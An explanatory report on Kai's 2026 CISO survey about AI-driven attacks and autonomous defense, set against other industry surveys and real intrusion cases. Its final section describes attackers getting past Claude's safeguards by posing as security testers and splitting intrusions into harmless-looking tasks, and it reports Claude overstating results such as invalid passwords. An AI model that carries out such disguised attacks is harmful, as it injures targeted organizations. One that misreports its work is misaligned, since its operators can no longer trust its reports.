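# The Kai report on AI-powered attacks and autonomous cyber defense

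## What does the Kai report say, and who published it?

In July 2026, Kai, a cybersecurity company in San Jose, California, published the *2026 State of Autonomous Defense Report*, a survey of 500 heads of corporate security. Kai argues that attackers use AI to find weaknesses and strike faster than security teams can respond, and that this gap is pushing organizations toward defenses that act by themselves.

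Most of the survey's questions are about finding and fixing weak points in a company's own systems before somebody breaks in. The easiest way to learn the terms used in this work is through a single case.

### A flaw, from discovery to fix

Suppose a hotel chain runs a file-sharing program with a mistake that lets anyone who sends a request in a certain odd form read the stored files without a password. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to break in.

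A researcher finds the mistake and privately tells the program's maker. On Monday, the maker releases a patch, an update that corrects it. A flaw that attackers exploit before its maker releases a patch is called a zero-day, but in this case the attackers learn about the flaw from the patch. They compare the new version of the program with the old one, see which lines changed, work out why, and have a working exploit by Thursday. The hotel chain remains vulnerable until it installs the patch.

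The chain's security team learns of the problem on Tuesday from a scanner, a program that checks the company's machines for known flaws. The scanner reports that the server runs the old version. Security people call this a finding, and nobody knows yet whether it matters. The server may be on an internal network that outsiders cannot reach, or the faulty feature may be switched off. In either case the finding is probably a false positive, meaning it poses no real danger. Somebody has to check, and the scanner has produced thousands of other findings that week.

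*Kai delivers preemptive exposure management with Claude* is a customer story from Anthropic, the AI company whose models Kai uses. In it, Kai's co-founder Damiano Bolzoni says that a skilled analyst can complete 10 to 20 thorough investigations a day, and that Kai's customers had millions of findings waiting. At 20 a day, one million findings would take 50,000 working days, about a year's work for 200 analysts. Bolzoni sells a replacement for this work, so his estimate may be low, but an ordinary security team couldn't clear the backlog by hand even if its analysts were five times as fast.

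Suppose the analyst gets to this finding and confirms that outsiders can reach the server. The next step is remediation, which means removing the vulnerability or making it harmless. The staff can install the patch, switch off the faulty feature, or block the odd requests before they reach the server. Installing the patch is the permanent fix, but it is often the slowest option because an update can break other programs that depend on the old version, and because the people who run the server are usually not the people who found the problem. They test the patch, agree on a quiet hour to install it, and finish on Wednesday of the following week, nine days after the patch came out and six days after attackers had a working exploit.

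Exposure management is the continuous work of finding, ranking, checking and fixing weaknesses across a whole organization. It is the responsibility of the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of an organization's security. The respondents to Kai's survey were CISOs.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The hotel chain could use an agent to check whether the server is reachable, read its settings, and prepare the change. An attacker could use one to compare the two versions of the program and write the exploit. Kai's argument depends on agents being able to do both.

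Two other terms appear throughout the survey and the coverage of it. Exposure management is "machine-led" when automated systems do most of the work and people have a smaller role. Autonomous defense goes further because the systems choose and carry out protective actions without a person approving each one. If a company automated nearly everything in the hotel example but had one employee approve each change before it went live, it would be machine-led but would not have an autonomous defense.

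### The company behind the survey

Galina Antova and Bolzoni founded Kai in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026). Antova, the chief executive, had earlier co-founded Claroty, a company that protects industrial systems. Bolzoni, the chief technology officer, had co-founded SecurityMatters, which worked on the security of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in factories and power plants. Forescout bought SecurityMatters in 2018, SecurityWeek editor Eduard Kovacs reports in *Kai Emerges From Stealth With $125M in Funding for AI Platform*.

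Kai worked out of public view until March 10, 2026, when it announced $125 million in funding over its first two investment rounds. The venture capital firm Evolution Equity Partners led the investment. Another investor, N47, had earlier invested in Claroty and knew Antova from there. N47 says in *Operating at the speed of AI* (2026) that it has held a stake in Kai since the company's inception. In its launch announcement, Kai (2026) claimed several large customers in energy, pharmaceuticals, car making and hospitality, and "more than seven figures in bookings" within ten months of writing its first line of code.

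Kai had already made the July report's main argument in that announcement. It wrote in March that attackers lead with AI and that human-driven processes cannot keep pace with machine-speed attacks. Antova described cybersecurity as becoming a contest between AI systems, which the side with richer data and faster action would win. Kai therefore held its conclusion before the survey of CISOs began three months later, and had already built a product on it, a system of AI agents that investigate findings and can act on them.

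Kai argues that defenders are held back by handoffs between security teams as well as by the speed of attackers. Fortune 500 companies buy an average of 80 to 120 separate security products, according to Antova in Cybercrime Magazine's *Kai* (2026), and each product has its own data and users. When one team finds a flaw with one tool, the flaw then waits for a second team that uses another. Adding staff or tools would not remove these handoffs. N47 makes the same argument in its investment note, using the example of a flaw in a company's software that passes from the application security team to a separate operations team. Kai concludes that a single set of agents should handle the work from beginning to end.

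Kai and its investors don't give enough support for removing human approval. If the delay comes from handoffs and slow investigation, a company could automate those and still have a person approve the final change. In the hotel example, that would remove most of the nine days. To justify removing the person too, Kai would have to show that approval itself takes time defenders can't spare, or that there are too many fixes for anyone to approve one at a time. Antova nevertheless told Cybercrime Magazine that the only chance is defense by AI agents that communicate with one another and act autonomously.

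Kai therefore has a commercial interest in what the survey found. The trade news site SecurityInfoWatch reported the results together with a newly released Kai feature, Auto Remediation, which sorts confirmed findings into those the system can fix itself and those that need a person. For the latter, it drafts a plan and prepares the change for the technical staff. Kai's commercial interest gave it reason to prefer some survey questions to others, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

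### When the survey ran and when the story appeared

The polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed the 500 CISOs between June 15 and June 29, 2026. They came from four markets, and all worked at private-sector companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. SecurityInfoWatch had the findings by July 29.

The headline under which the story spread, *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, came later. Two education technology magazines, THE Journal and Campus Technology, both used it on August 10 for almost the same text. They count as one account of the survey because neither includes a figure that the other lacks. The findings below come from these press reports, not Kai's full document, and the reports differ in a few places where the wording matters.

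### Who is ahead, and who feels ready

Of the CISOs surveyed, 63% said attackers have the advantage and 18% said defenders do. The remaining 19% presumably saw the two as even or had no view. SecurityInfoWatch describes the attackers' advantage as a result of AI.

Some 89% of the same CISOs called their own organization prepared for AI-driven attacks, including 28% who called it very prepared and 61% who chose a weaker description. Even if every CISO who felt unprepared also thought that attackers were ahead, at least half of the whole sample must have believed both that attackers are winning and that their own company is ready. These opinions are compatible, because a CISO can believe that the average company is losing while their own is holding up, or can mean by "prepared" that the company has a plan and a budget. But the 89% is weak evidence of strong defenses, and Cybercrime Magazine,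 in promoting Kai's case, contrasted it with the amount of manual work that the same survey found.

### How the work gets done now

The survey focuses mainly on that manual work. About 65% of the CISOs said at least half of their vulnerability and exposure management is manual. Only 6% called their approach primarily machine-led, according to THE Journal.

Sixty percent said their organization takes more than a week to remediate a vulnerability rated "critical", the top band in the usual severity ratings. The hotel chain in the example, which took nine days, would be in this majority. Forty-eight percent said that a quarter or more of their known vulnerabilities stay open for longer than 30 days. This 48% is a share of companies, not of vulnerabilities, and the share of old flaws at any one of these companies could be 25% or 90%.

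Neither number separates flaws that attackers could reach from flaws they could not. A security team that fixes an exposed server in two days but leaves a low-risk flaw on an isolated machine for two months may be working sensibly, yet with enough such machines it would still count toward the 48%. The one-week figure is more worrying because it concerns critical flaws, where the reasons for waiting are weaker.

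SecurityInfoWatch reports that 77% of the CISOs also said vulnerability management contributes at least moderately to burnout in their teams. THE Journal reports that 78% said it contributes, including 17% who called it a major contributor. The one-point difference may come from rounding.

### What companies let machines do

Companies automate the early stages of the work more readily than the last one. In the survey, 55% allow automated asset discovery and inventory (keeping an up-to-date list of every machine and program the company owns), 49% allow automated prioritization (ranking flaws by urgency), and 32% allow automated remediation (fixing them).

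The order follows how much harm a mistake can do. If an automated inventory misses a server or a ranking puts a flaw too low, the company is somewhat worse informed, and a person may still catch the error. A bad automated fix can take the booking system offline. The figures of only about half for discovery and ranking are more surprising, since neither task changes anything on a running machine and scanners have done much of both for years. Perhaps some CISOs took "automated" to mean that no person checks the result.

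The most important number in the survey for Kai's claim about autonomous defense is 32%, and press reports describe it differently. THE Journal reports that 32% of organizations allow automated remediation actions "without human approval", which describes autonomous defense. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 32% permit automated remediation actions but doesn't mention approval. Its wording would also cover ordinary automation, such as a system that installs a patch after an employee has agreed to it.

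Another result is consistent with both wordings. More than 60% of the CISOs said that automated actions, and checking whether a fix has worked, still require human intervention. If 32% let machines act alone and these companies do not, the two groups would make up nearly the whole sample, which fits the stronger wording. But a company can also permit automated remediation and require a person's approval for it, which fits the weaker one. On either reading, the 32% counts any company that allows such actions at all, whether it would let a system update web browsers overnight or reconfigure its main servers.

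### What holds them back

CISOs most often named a lack of trust in automated decisions as an obstacle (52%), followed by governance and compliance (43%), gaps in skills and talent (38%), and budget (21%). These figures add up to 154%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. The total suggests that 52% included lack of trust among their barriers, although SecurityInfoWatch and THE Journal both write that 52% called it the biggest.

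When asked what would help, 52% of the CISOs said auditability and explainability would make them more confident in letting machines carry out remediation. Auditability means that someone can check afterwards what the system did and what information it acted on. Explainability means that a person can follow the system's reasons for an action. The match between the two 52% figures is a coincidence or close to one; nothing in the coverage indicates that the same CISOs gave both answers.

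THE Journal concludes from budget's low place in the list that organizations are waiting for confidence in AI systems more than for money. The survey figures support that, within their limits. Bolzoni reports something similar in Anthropic's customer story, where he says the CISOs he met would not let a system act autonomously unless it performed at the level of their best analysts. The survey figures don't cover that condition. The system has to be right, which auditing can't ensure, though a record of every action and a readable explanation would help a CISO see that it is.

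Governance and compliance, at 43%, deserve more attention than the coverage gives them. A CISO who fully trusts a system may still work under rules that require a named person to approve each change to a payment system or a medical device. Better AI would not remove that requirement. The company would have to change its rules, and it could not do so alone if the requirement came from a regulator.

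### What they expect next

At the time of the survey, 35% of the CISOs described their approach as mostly or primarily machine-led. Since 6% chose "primarily", 29% must have chosen "mostly". The 35% and the 65% who called at least half of their work manual add up to 100%, so the two figures are probably complementary shares of the same result.

Within 12 to 18 months, 45% of respondents expect to be mostly or primarily machine-led, a rise of ten percentage points, or about 50 of the 500 respondents. This is the only comparison over time in the published findings. Because this was the report's first edition, there are no earlier results to compare, and the "push" toward autonomous defense in the August headline is based on CISOs' forecasts about their own companies. The published figures don't show why they expect the change. Fear of AI-driven attacks is a plausible reason, but so are burnout,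 the backlog, and better tools.

Kai concludes that the next phase of corporate defense will depend less on whether organizations adopt automation than on how quickly they come to trust it to act. Antova later said, in November, that attackers have the upper hand for now, but that advances in the leading AI models would probably give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*). She made this conditional on organizations investing in faster defenses to match the attackers. The CISOs in her company's survey expect to move more slowly than that would seem to require. By their forecasts, more than half of these large companies will still do at least half of the work by hand at the end of 2027.

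## How far can the survey's numbers be trusted?

The press accounts give little detail about how Wakefield Research ran Kai's survey beyond its size, dates, $500 million revenue minimum and number of markets. SecurityInfoWatch calls the survey global, and THE Journal describes the respondents as CISOs worldwide, but neither names the four markets.

The choice of markets could matter a lot. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by another security company, covers more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. In Japan 77% felt unprepared for AI-driven attacks, compared with 21% in Brazil, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *87% of Security Professionals See More AI Threats*, which reprints Darktrace's own account. If Wakefield's four markets included Brazil but not Japan, that alone would have raised the share of Kai's respondents who called their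 organizations prepared, which was 89%.

The accounts also leave out how Wakefield found its CISOs, how many of those it approached took part, how it worded the questions, and whether it weighted the answers. (Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the real mix of countries or industries.) Other sponsors disclose more. The consulting firm EY (2026) polled 500 security leaders online between December 19, 2025, and January 8, 2026. All were full-time US employees at director level or above, and their organizations spanned 12 industries and had at least $500 million in revenue, the same minimum as in Kai's survey. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a report from the security training institute SANS, prints many of the questions beside the answers.

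Kai's sample is better than EY's and KPMG's in one respect, because everyone in it is a CISO. More than half of EY's respondents (284 of 500) ranked below the executive level, and only about 13% of the 310 US security leaders surveyed for KPMG's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) were CISOs. A company normally has one CISO, so Kai's 500 answers probably describe close to 500 companies, while a survey of directors can include several people from the same company.

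Kai's sample did not include small firms, schools or governments. Most readers of the two education magazines that carried the August story therefore work at the kinds of organizations that Wakefield did not survey, and results from large companies may not apply to them. AI use varied by size even among companies with revenue above $1 billion. KPMG found that 29% of those below $10 billion had fully integrated AI into their security work, compared with 16% to 21% of the larger ones. A school district with two IT staff could be far behind all of them, though it could be ahead in patching if it relies on automatic updates because nobody has time to approve them.

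### What the margin of error covers

Suppose Wakefield had drawn its 500 CISOs at random from all the CISOs at such companies. The share who gave a particular answer would still differ a little from the true share, by the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.63 and *n* = 500, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true share of CISOs who think attackers have the advantage would probably lie between 59% and 67%. The margin is smaller for percentages further from 50%. It is 3.4 points for the 18% who favor defenders and 2.1 points for the 6% who call their approach primarily machine-led. The margin is larger for subgroups. If each market supplied 125 CISOs, the margin for a 63% result in one market would be about 8.5 points.

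The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, which polls of executives rarely use. The pollster invites the people it can reach and counts those who agree to answer. A CISO who worries about AI attacks may be more willing to answer a survey about them. Suppose that CISOs who think attackers are ahead were twice as likely to take part as other CISOs. A true share of 46% would then appear in the results as 63%, because (2 × 46) / (2 × 46 + 54) = 0.63. Surveying 5,000 CISOs with the same bias would still give 63%, even though the calculated margin of error would be only 1.3 points.

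It is reasonable to conclude that more CISOs at large companies think attackers are ahead than think defenders are. In the survey, 63% said attackers were ahead and 18% said defenders were. For the true shares to be equal, CISOs who think attackers are ahead would have to be 3.5 times as likely to take part as those who favor defenders, which is hard to believe in a survey of busy people on a topic they all deal with. It is less safe to conclude that nearly two-thirds of CISOs at large companies think attackers are ahead.

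No formula accounts for the effect of a question's wording. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 63% of CISOs said attackers have the advantage because of AI, while THE Journal gives the same figure without mentioning AI as the cause. Many security people have long thought that attackers have the easier job, since they need to find only one weakness. A CISO who thinks so could agree with THE Journal's version of the statement and reject SecurityInfoWatch's. Until Kai's exact question is known, the 63% shouldn't be treated as the share of CISOs who think AI gives attackers the advantage.

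Rounding can explain why one press account gives 77% for burnout and another 78%, without either having miscalculated. If 303 of the 500 CISOs called vulnerability management a moderate contributor and 84 called it a major one, the shares would be 60.6% and 16.8%. Rounding these to 61% and 17% before adding them gives 78%, while rounding the combined share of 77.4% gives 77%.

### What a CISO can and cannot report

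The published figures mix respondents' opinions about who is winning, reports of what their companies do now, and expectations about next year. None of them measures how fast attackers are, although Kai's argument starts from attackers' speed.

A CISO knows only about the attacks that their own company's tools or staff detected. The records usually show what the intruder did, but seldom whether a person or a language model wrote the exploit. Even so, 48% of security leaders in EY's study estimated that AI had enabled at least a quarter of their organization's incidents in the past year, according to Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026). Bromiley reports that 78% of the SANS respondents' organizations had seen AI-enabled attacks, 45% with confirmed attacks and 33% with suspected ones. He doesn't explain what counted as confirmation. Figures like these show how common the suspicion is, but they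 can't establish how much AI speeds attackers up.

CISOs are better placed to describe their own company's work, but the published wording of the questions leaves room for different answers. When asked how long a critical vulnerability takes to remediate, one CISO may have given the average time, another the slowest, and a third a figure remembered from a recent bad month. Executives may also have a more favorable view of the work than the people who do it. SANS asked 57 senior leaders and its main sample of 536 practitioners an identically worded question, and 50% of the leaders said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. Bromiley treats the gap as a real difference in perception. It may be, but with only 57 leaders, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 13.6 points, and the two groups may work at different organizations.

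Questions about readiness produce the least useful answers, because the results depend so much on the degree of readiness asked about. In Kai's survey, 89% felt prepared and 28% very prepared. Help Net Security's *Attackers are moving at machine speed, defenders are still in meetings* reports a survey by the software company Ivanti in which 30% said their organization was well prepared for current types of attack. In EY's study, fewer than half were strongly confident that they could withstand a major AI-enabled breach. By contrast, in a global survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers for Arctic Wolf (2026), a company that runs security operations for its customers, 96% were confident that their teams could keep pace with today's threats.

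Of those same 1,350 people, 63% reported a significant security incident in the past year, so at least 59% were confident and had recently had a serious incident. Similarly, in KPMG's figures, 78% of organizations with high cybersecurity maturity had at least one breach. A well-run company can have a breach and deal with it well, so the confidence isn't necessarily foolish. But a CISO's statement that the company is prepared is little evidence of whether an attack would succeed, and the 28% in Kai's survey is a better guide to real confidence than the 89%.

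### How much the wording matters

Several other organizations asked security leaders about AI and automation within a year of Kai's survey. Their results vary widely, but they make more sense when arranged by how much each answer commits a company to doing. Channel Dive reports that 95% of EY's respondents were already deploying AI in security operations. Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), based on 650 CISOs worldwide, found 39% exploring AI agents for security work. The security vendor Strike48 surveyed 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors for its *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) and found 22% ready to automate basic analyst tasks.

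| Survey | Respondents | What the answer says about the organization | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 500 | Is deploying AI in security operations | 95% |
| Arctic Wolf | 1,350 | Uses large language models | 94% |
| Bromiley (SANS) | 536 | Actively uses AI in its security strategy | 78% |
| Darktrace | 1,500+ | Has generative AI among its security tools | 77% |
| Splunk | 650 | Is exploring AI agents for security | 39% |
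| Kai | 500 | Runs exposure management mostly or primarily by machine | 35% |
| KPMG | 310 | Has fully integrated AI into security | 24% |
| Strike48 | 100 | Is ready to automate basic analyst tasks | 22% |
| Arctic Wolf | 1,350 | Has made AI central to its security strategy | 14% |
| Bromiley (SANS) | AI users among the 536 | Lets AI operate with very little oversight | 7% |
| Kai | 500 | Runs exposure management primarily by machine | 6% |

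Surveys with similar questions got similar results. In KPMG's survey, 24% reported full integration and 53% partial use, for a total of 77%. Scoop's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report that also found 77% of organizations using AI in security. The SANS figure is close, at 78%, though it is inflated because everyone in the sample worked at an organization that already used AI or planned to. EY's 95% is higher, but it may include companies that count a trial as deployment, since Channel Dive reports that two-thirds of the executives said they were still testing AI products.

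Kai's 6% is also close to a result from the SANS survey, in which 7% of those using AI, or between 5% and 6% of the whole sample, called their deployment fully autonomous. The questions differ, since a system can do nearly all of the work and still wait for approval. Even so, two surveys with different sponsors and different kinds of respondent both found that only about one organization in 20 has handed most of the job to AI.

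Kai's 35% is not a reliable measure of how many companies AI defends. Only 39% of Splunk's CISOs were even exploring AI agents, so it is unlikely that 35% of Kai's had agents doing most of their exposure management. "Machine-led" in Kai's survey probably includes older automation, such as scheduled scans, fixed rules for ranking findings, and software that distributes updates overnight.

Strike48's survey is the clearest example of how a question's wording can change the result. Eighty-four percent of its respondents agreed that AI agents should do "L1" work, the first sorting of incoming alerts that junior analysts do, but only 22% were ready to automate basic L1 tasks. With 100 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, far too little to explain a gap of 62. Many respondents approve of the idea but don't feel able to carry it out. Strike48 published both figures,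 though a sponsor could have used either one alone to support a headline about enthusiasm or reluctance.

Survey results also depend on the question and the answers offered. Kai's respondents named lack of trust in automated decisions as an obstacle more often than anything else. In Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape*, the top-rated obstacle is insufficient knowledge and skills about AI. But Darktrace asked what holds organizations back from defending against AI-powered threats, and distrust of automated decisions could not have come first because it was not among the eight obstacles ranked. Similarly, only 21% of Kai's CISOs called budget an obstacle to automation, while 85% of EY's respondents who use AI in security said their budget was insufficient to meet AI-enabled threats. A CISO could consistently give both answers because the questions differ.

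The other surveys also help with the biggest disagreement in coverage of Kai's report, over whether the 32% of companies that permit automated remediation do so "without human approval", as THE Journal has it. SANS asked practitioners where they were confident in AI decisions made without human interaction, and 37% chose incident response. In Arctic Wolf's survey, 53% trusted AI to carry out narrow actions such as blocking a malicious internet address at the firewall. These figures make 32% a believable share for companies that let a machine make some fixes alone. It would be oddly low for companies that permit any automated fixes, including those a human approves, because large companies have long used software that installs updates. THE Journal's wording is therefore probably right, but this is an inference from other people's surveys, and Kai could settle it by publishing the survey question.

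Kai's figure for prioritization can also be compared with the SANS survey. Forty percent of the SANS practitioners were confident in AI ranking vulnerabilities without review, while 49% of Kai's CISOs said their companies allow automated ranking. Companies may be letting machines do some work that their staff don't fully trust them to do, or Kai's figure may include simple sorting by severity score, which needs no AI.

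### Who gains from the answers

Kai sells AI agents that investigate and fix vulnerabilities, and its survey found that companies do too much of that work by hand. Other sponsors' findings also fit their business. Absolute Security's *The State of Enterprise Cyber Resilience Research Series* uses a survey of 1,000 American and British CISOs to explain why defense and recovery "can no longer be manual". SANS sells training, and Bromiley finds that a skills gap underlies every operational problem in the SANS survey. KPMG advises companies on governance and recommends a formal governance program.

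A survey can favor its sponsor without anyone tampering with the numbers, because the sponsor chooses the questions. Hiring Wakefield makes it less likely that anyone invented or altered answers, but it doesn't broaden the list of questions. Kai's published figures include the share of work that is manual and the share of flaws that stay open, but not how often an automated change has taken a system down. A CISO would want to know that before switching on automated fixes, but a company that sells them has little reason to ask.

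Several of Kai's results, however, go against its commercial interest, which makes them somewhat more credible. Kai sells protection from AI attacks, so it gains little by reporting that 89% of its potential customers feel prepared, that only 32% allow automated fixes, or that 52% named distrust of automated decisions as a barrier.

The survey's findings about distrust of AI don't deserve full trust, because a vendor can use that distrust to sell its product. If customers lack confidence in automated decisions, the vendor can offer audit trails and explanations, and Kai's respondents said they wanted both. Strike48 promises to tell readers of its report what would change security leaders' minds. Arctic Wolf's CISO says of the company's own survey that the future belongs to organizations that combine trusted AI with human expertise, which is close to a description of Arctic Wolf's product.

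The better reason to believe in the distrust is that it also appears in surveys whose sponsors sell quite different things. KPMG's respondents, surveyed in October 2025, eight months before Kai's, ranked trusting AI's recommendations to be accurate, reliable and explainable as the hardest part of using AI in security. In the SANS survey, transparency in AI decisions was the most common concern, at 40%. About two-thirds of SANS respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, which Bromiley attributes to wider use. Reluctance to let these tools act alone therefore looks more like a judgment based on experience with them than a fear of new technology.

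### Is anything "pushing" companies?

THE Journal writes that the speed gap between attackers and defenders "is pushing" organizations toward AI systems with a more active role. That is true only if organizations are moving toward such systems and the speed gap is one of the reasons.

Kai's evidence of change is that the share of companies that are mostly or primarily machine-led is expected to rise from 35% to 45%. Both numbers come from one survey, so the rise is a forecast and not a trend, and it isn't entirely clear what was being forecast. SecurityInfoWatch says the 35% is expected to become 45%, which suggests that CISOs were predicting their own companies' progress. THE Journal writes that 45% expect vulnerability and exposure management "to become" mostly or primarily machine-led, which could also refer to the profession in general. In that case the two figures measure different things,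 and the difference between them isn't an expected rise.

If the forecasts do concern the CISOs' own companies, the rise may still involve little change. Few of the machine-led companies are "primarily" machine-led, and the threshold for "mostly" appears to be half of the work. A company would cross it by cutting the manual share of its exposure management from 55% to 45%. Fifty companies doing this would account for the whole ten-point rise.

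EY's respondents expected much faster change. According to Georgia CEO, they expected the share who say AI agents largely run their detection of advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time) to rise from 30% to 62% in two years, and the share for identity and access management to rise from 23% to 51%. Of EY's six areas, defense against deepfakes and impersonation had the smallest expected increase, at 19 points. If the change in Kai's survey continued at the same rate, it would be between 13 and 20 points over two years. Part of the gap may be because most of EY's six areas involve spotting or screening something, which companies hand to machines more readily than changes to running systems.

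A looser question produced an even higher figure. In a survey featured in Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), 91% of security practitioners said they planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That would include a practitioner whose company now lets AI do nothing on its own and plans only to let it close duplicate alerts next year.

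SANS asked about AI use two years in a row, which gives better evidence than forecasts. The share of respondents actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Different people may have answered each year, but a 28-point rise is too large to dismiss. Companies are moving toward AI in security, but how fast they are moving toward autonomous defense is much less certain, because using AI is very different from letting it act unsupervised.

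The cause is harder to establish, because fast attackers are only one of several plausible explanations. Another is familiarity with AI. Geller (2026), in *Businesses expand AI’s cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows*, reports on a separate quarterly KPMG survey in which only 8% of organizations still experimenting with AI had deployed AI-assisted cyber defenses. Companies with more AI experience were more likely to have them. A company that has spent two years using AI for customer service and accounting may extend it to security without a particular attack in mind.

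Tight budgets and staff shortages are also plausible causes. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes AI as the main driver of new security spending while overall budgets hardly grow. A CISO with more findings every month and no more money would look for automation even if attackers did not improve. KPMG's respondents most often named a lack of qualified professionals as a high-impact challenge (53%), and Kai's respondents reported burnout. Yet 74% of the leaders KPMG surveyed expected their security teams to grow by more than 11% over two or three years, so many companies plan to add both automation and staff.

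Some organizations also get AI without making much of a decision to adopt it. Microsoft Copilot, which many companies get with their office software, was the most common AI tool in the SANS survey, at 53%. Arctic Wolf found that 51% of buyers require AI features when they compare security vendors, and vendors respond by adding them. A US directive on patching puts further pressure on some organizations.

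The SANS leaders came closest to answering the question directly. 63% said their priorities had shifted over the past year toward using AI for defense, and 16% said toward protecting against AI-enabled threats. That could mean leaders are adopting AI defenses more because the tools are useful than because of AI attacks. But a leader who buys them because of AI attacks might reasonably have picked either answer, and the figures come from only 57 leaders.

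Kai claims that the threat is pushing companies toward autonomous defense, and it could test this with answers it already has. About 315 of the CISOs it surveyed think attackers have the advantage, and about 90 think defenders do. If the claim is right, the 315 should be more likely than the 90 to work at companies that already allow automated remediation or expect to become machine-led soon. With groups of this size, Kai could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. A difference wouldn't prove the cause, since companies with worried CISOs may differ in other ways, such as having had a recent breach. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that fear of faster attackers is driving companies toward autonomous defense.

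## Are attackers using AI to work faster?

Kai claims that AI has sped up attackers' reconnaissance (learning which machines a target has and what runs on them), their discovery of flaws, and the attacks themselves. People who investigate real intrusions can best check this because they have logs, recovered code and sometimes the attackers' own files. Most of them work for companies that sell security products or AI models, so they too may gain from an alarming answer.

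### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

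People chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small jobs. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and each job looked harmless on its own. Several copies of Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators approved the important steps: moving from looking to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and making the final choice of data to take.

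Anthropic gives timings for two tasks. Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude 1 to 4 hours and the operator 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest times went with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator supplied 3% to 5% of the total working time.

These timings are relevant to Kai's argument against requiring human approval, though Anthropic doesn't discuss that argument. The attackers kept a person in charge of the most consequential steps, which delayed them by only minutes. A defender who did the same might also lose only minutes, as long as someone with the authority to decide is available.

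Anthropic could see what the AI did because the attackers used its service. At the peak, they sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so its estimate may leave out work the group did with other tools.

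Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make it hard to estimate how much time the group saved, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a human team would have needed for the same campaign. Anthropic therefore gives much stronger evidence of how much of the work AI did than of how much time it saved.

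### Reconnaissance

In that campaign, Claude did the reconnaissance with almost no human guidance, cataloguing hundreds of services on the targets' networks and tracking several targets at once.

A Chinese-speaking cybercrime group that Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, calls UAT-10147 searched far more widely, attacking web servers around the world. In the August 2026 Talos newsletter *Is cyber missing the marque*, Baccio reports that the group used AI to write attack plans, automate and troubleshoot exploits, and develop its own malware. CyberInsider reports that Talos found two AI tools for security testing on the group's servers, along with AI-written scripts and guides. One guide contained details from an actual intrusion, so the group was evidently using this material and not just experimenting with it.

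Talos learned more because the group had left a server publicly accessible. According to *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026), the 6,360 files on it included target lists covering 656,857 systems, of which the group had marked 20,427 as high interest. Chen writes that AI supported the group's scanning and break-in attempts, while the group itself selected targets and changed its approach.

Talos judged that AI had probably created 209 of the files, or about 3%. The signs were mixed or inconclusive for the rest, so 3% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of AI's share. Talos used language models to help sort the files. Chen warns that questions of AI authorship needed much more human checking than simple summaries did, because the models were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions.

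The length of the target lists is weak evidence of how much AI helped, because the group found its targets with scanning tools and search services that existed years before today's language models. One person could scan the internet quickly with those. AI probably contributed more to the variety of the search, because it helped the group write or adapt tests for many different products. That work would otherwise require somebody who knew each product.

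Despite all this scanning, the group had little success. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) collects the counts from Talos's account. The group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers with one web-hosting control panel, or about 0.2%. It also ran code on 18 Windows web servers and reached the protected controls of 19 servers with another hosting panel. The total is at most 61 servers, or about one for every 10,800 systems on the lists, although the group did not try every exploit on every system. Sixty servers may still be worthwhile for a criminal if the search cost almost nothing.

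Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case on July 30 that is better evidence of AI reconnaissance itself. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker connected the DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program. The agent listed targets and their flaws, looked for suitable exploit tools, and started attacks without a person stepping in. It also handled one of the slower parts of the job, reading the list of results and acting on it, which an ordinary scanner leaves to a person.

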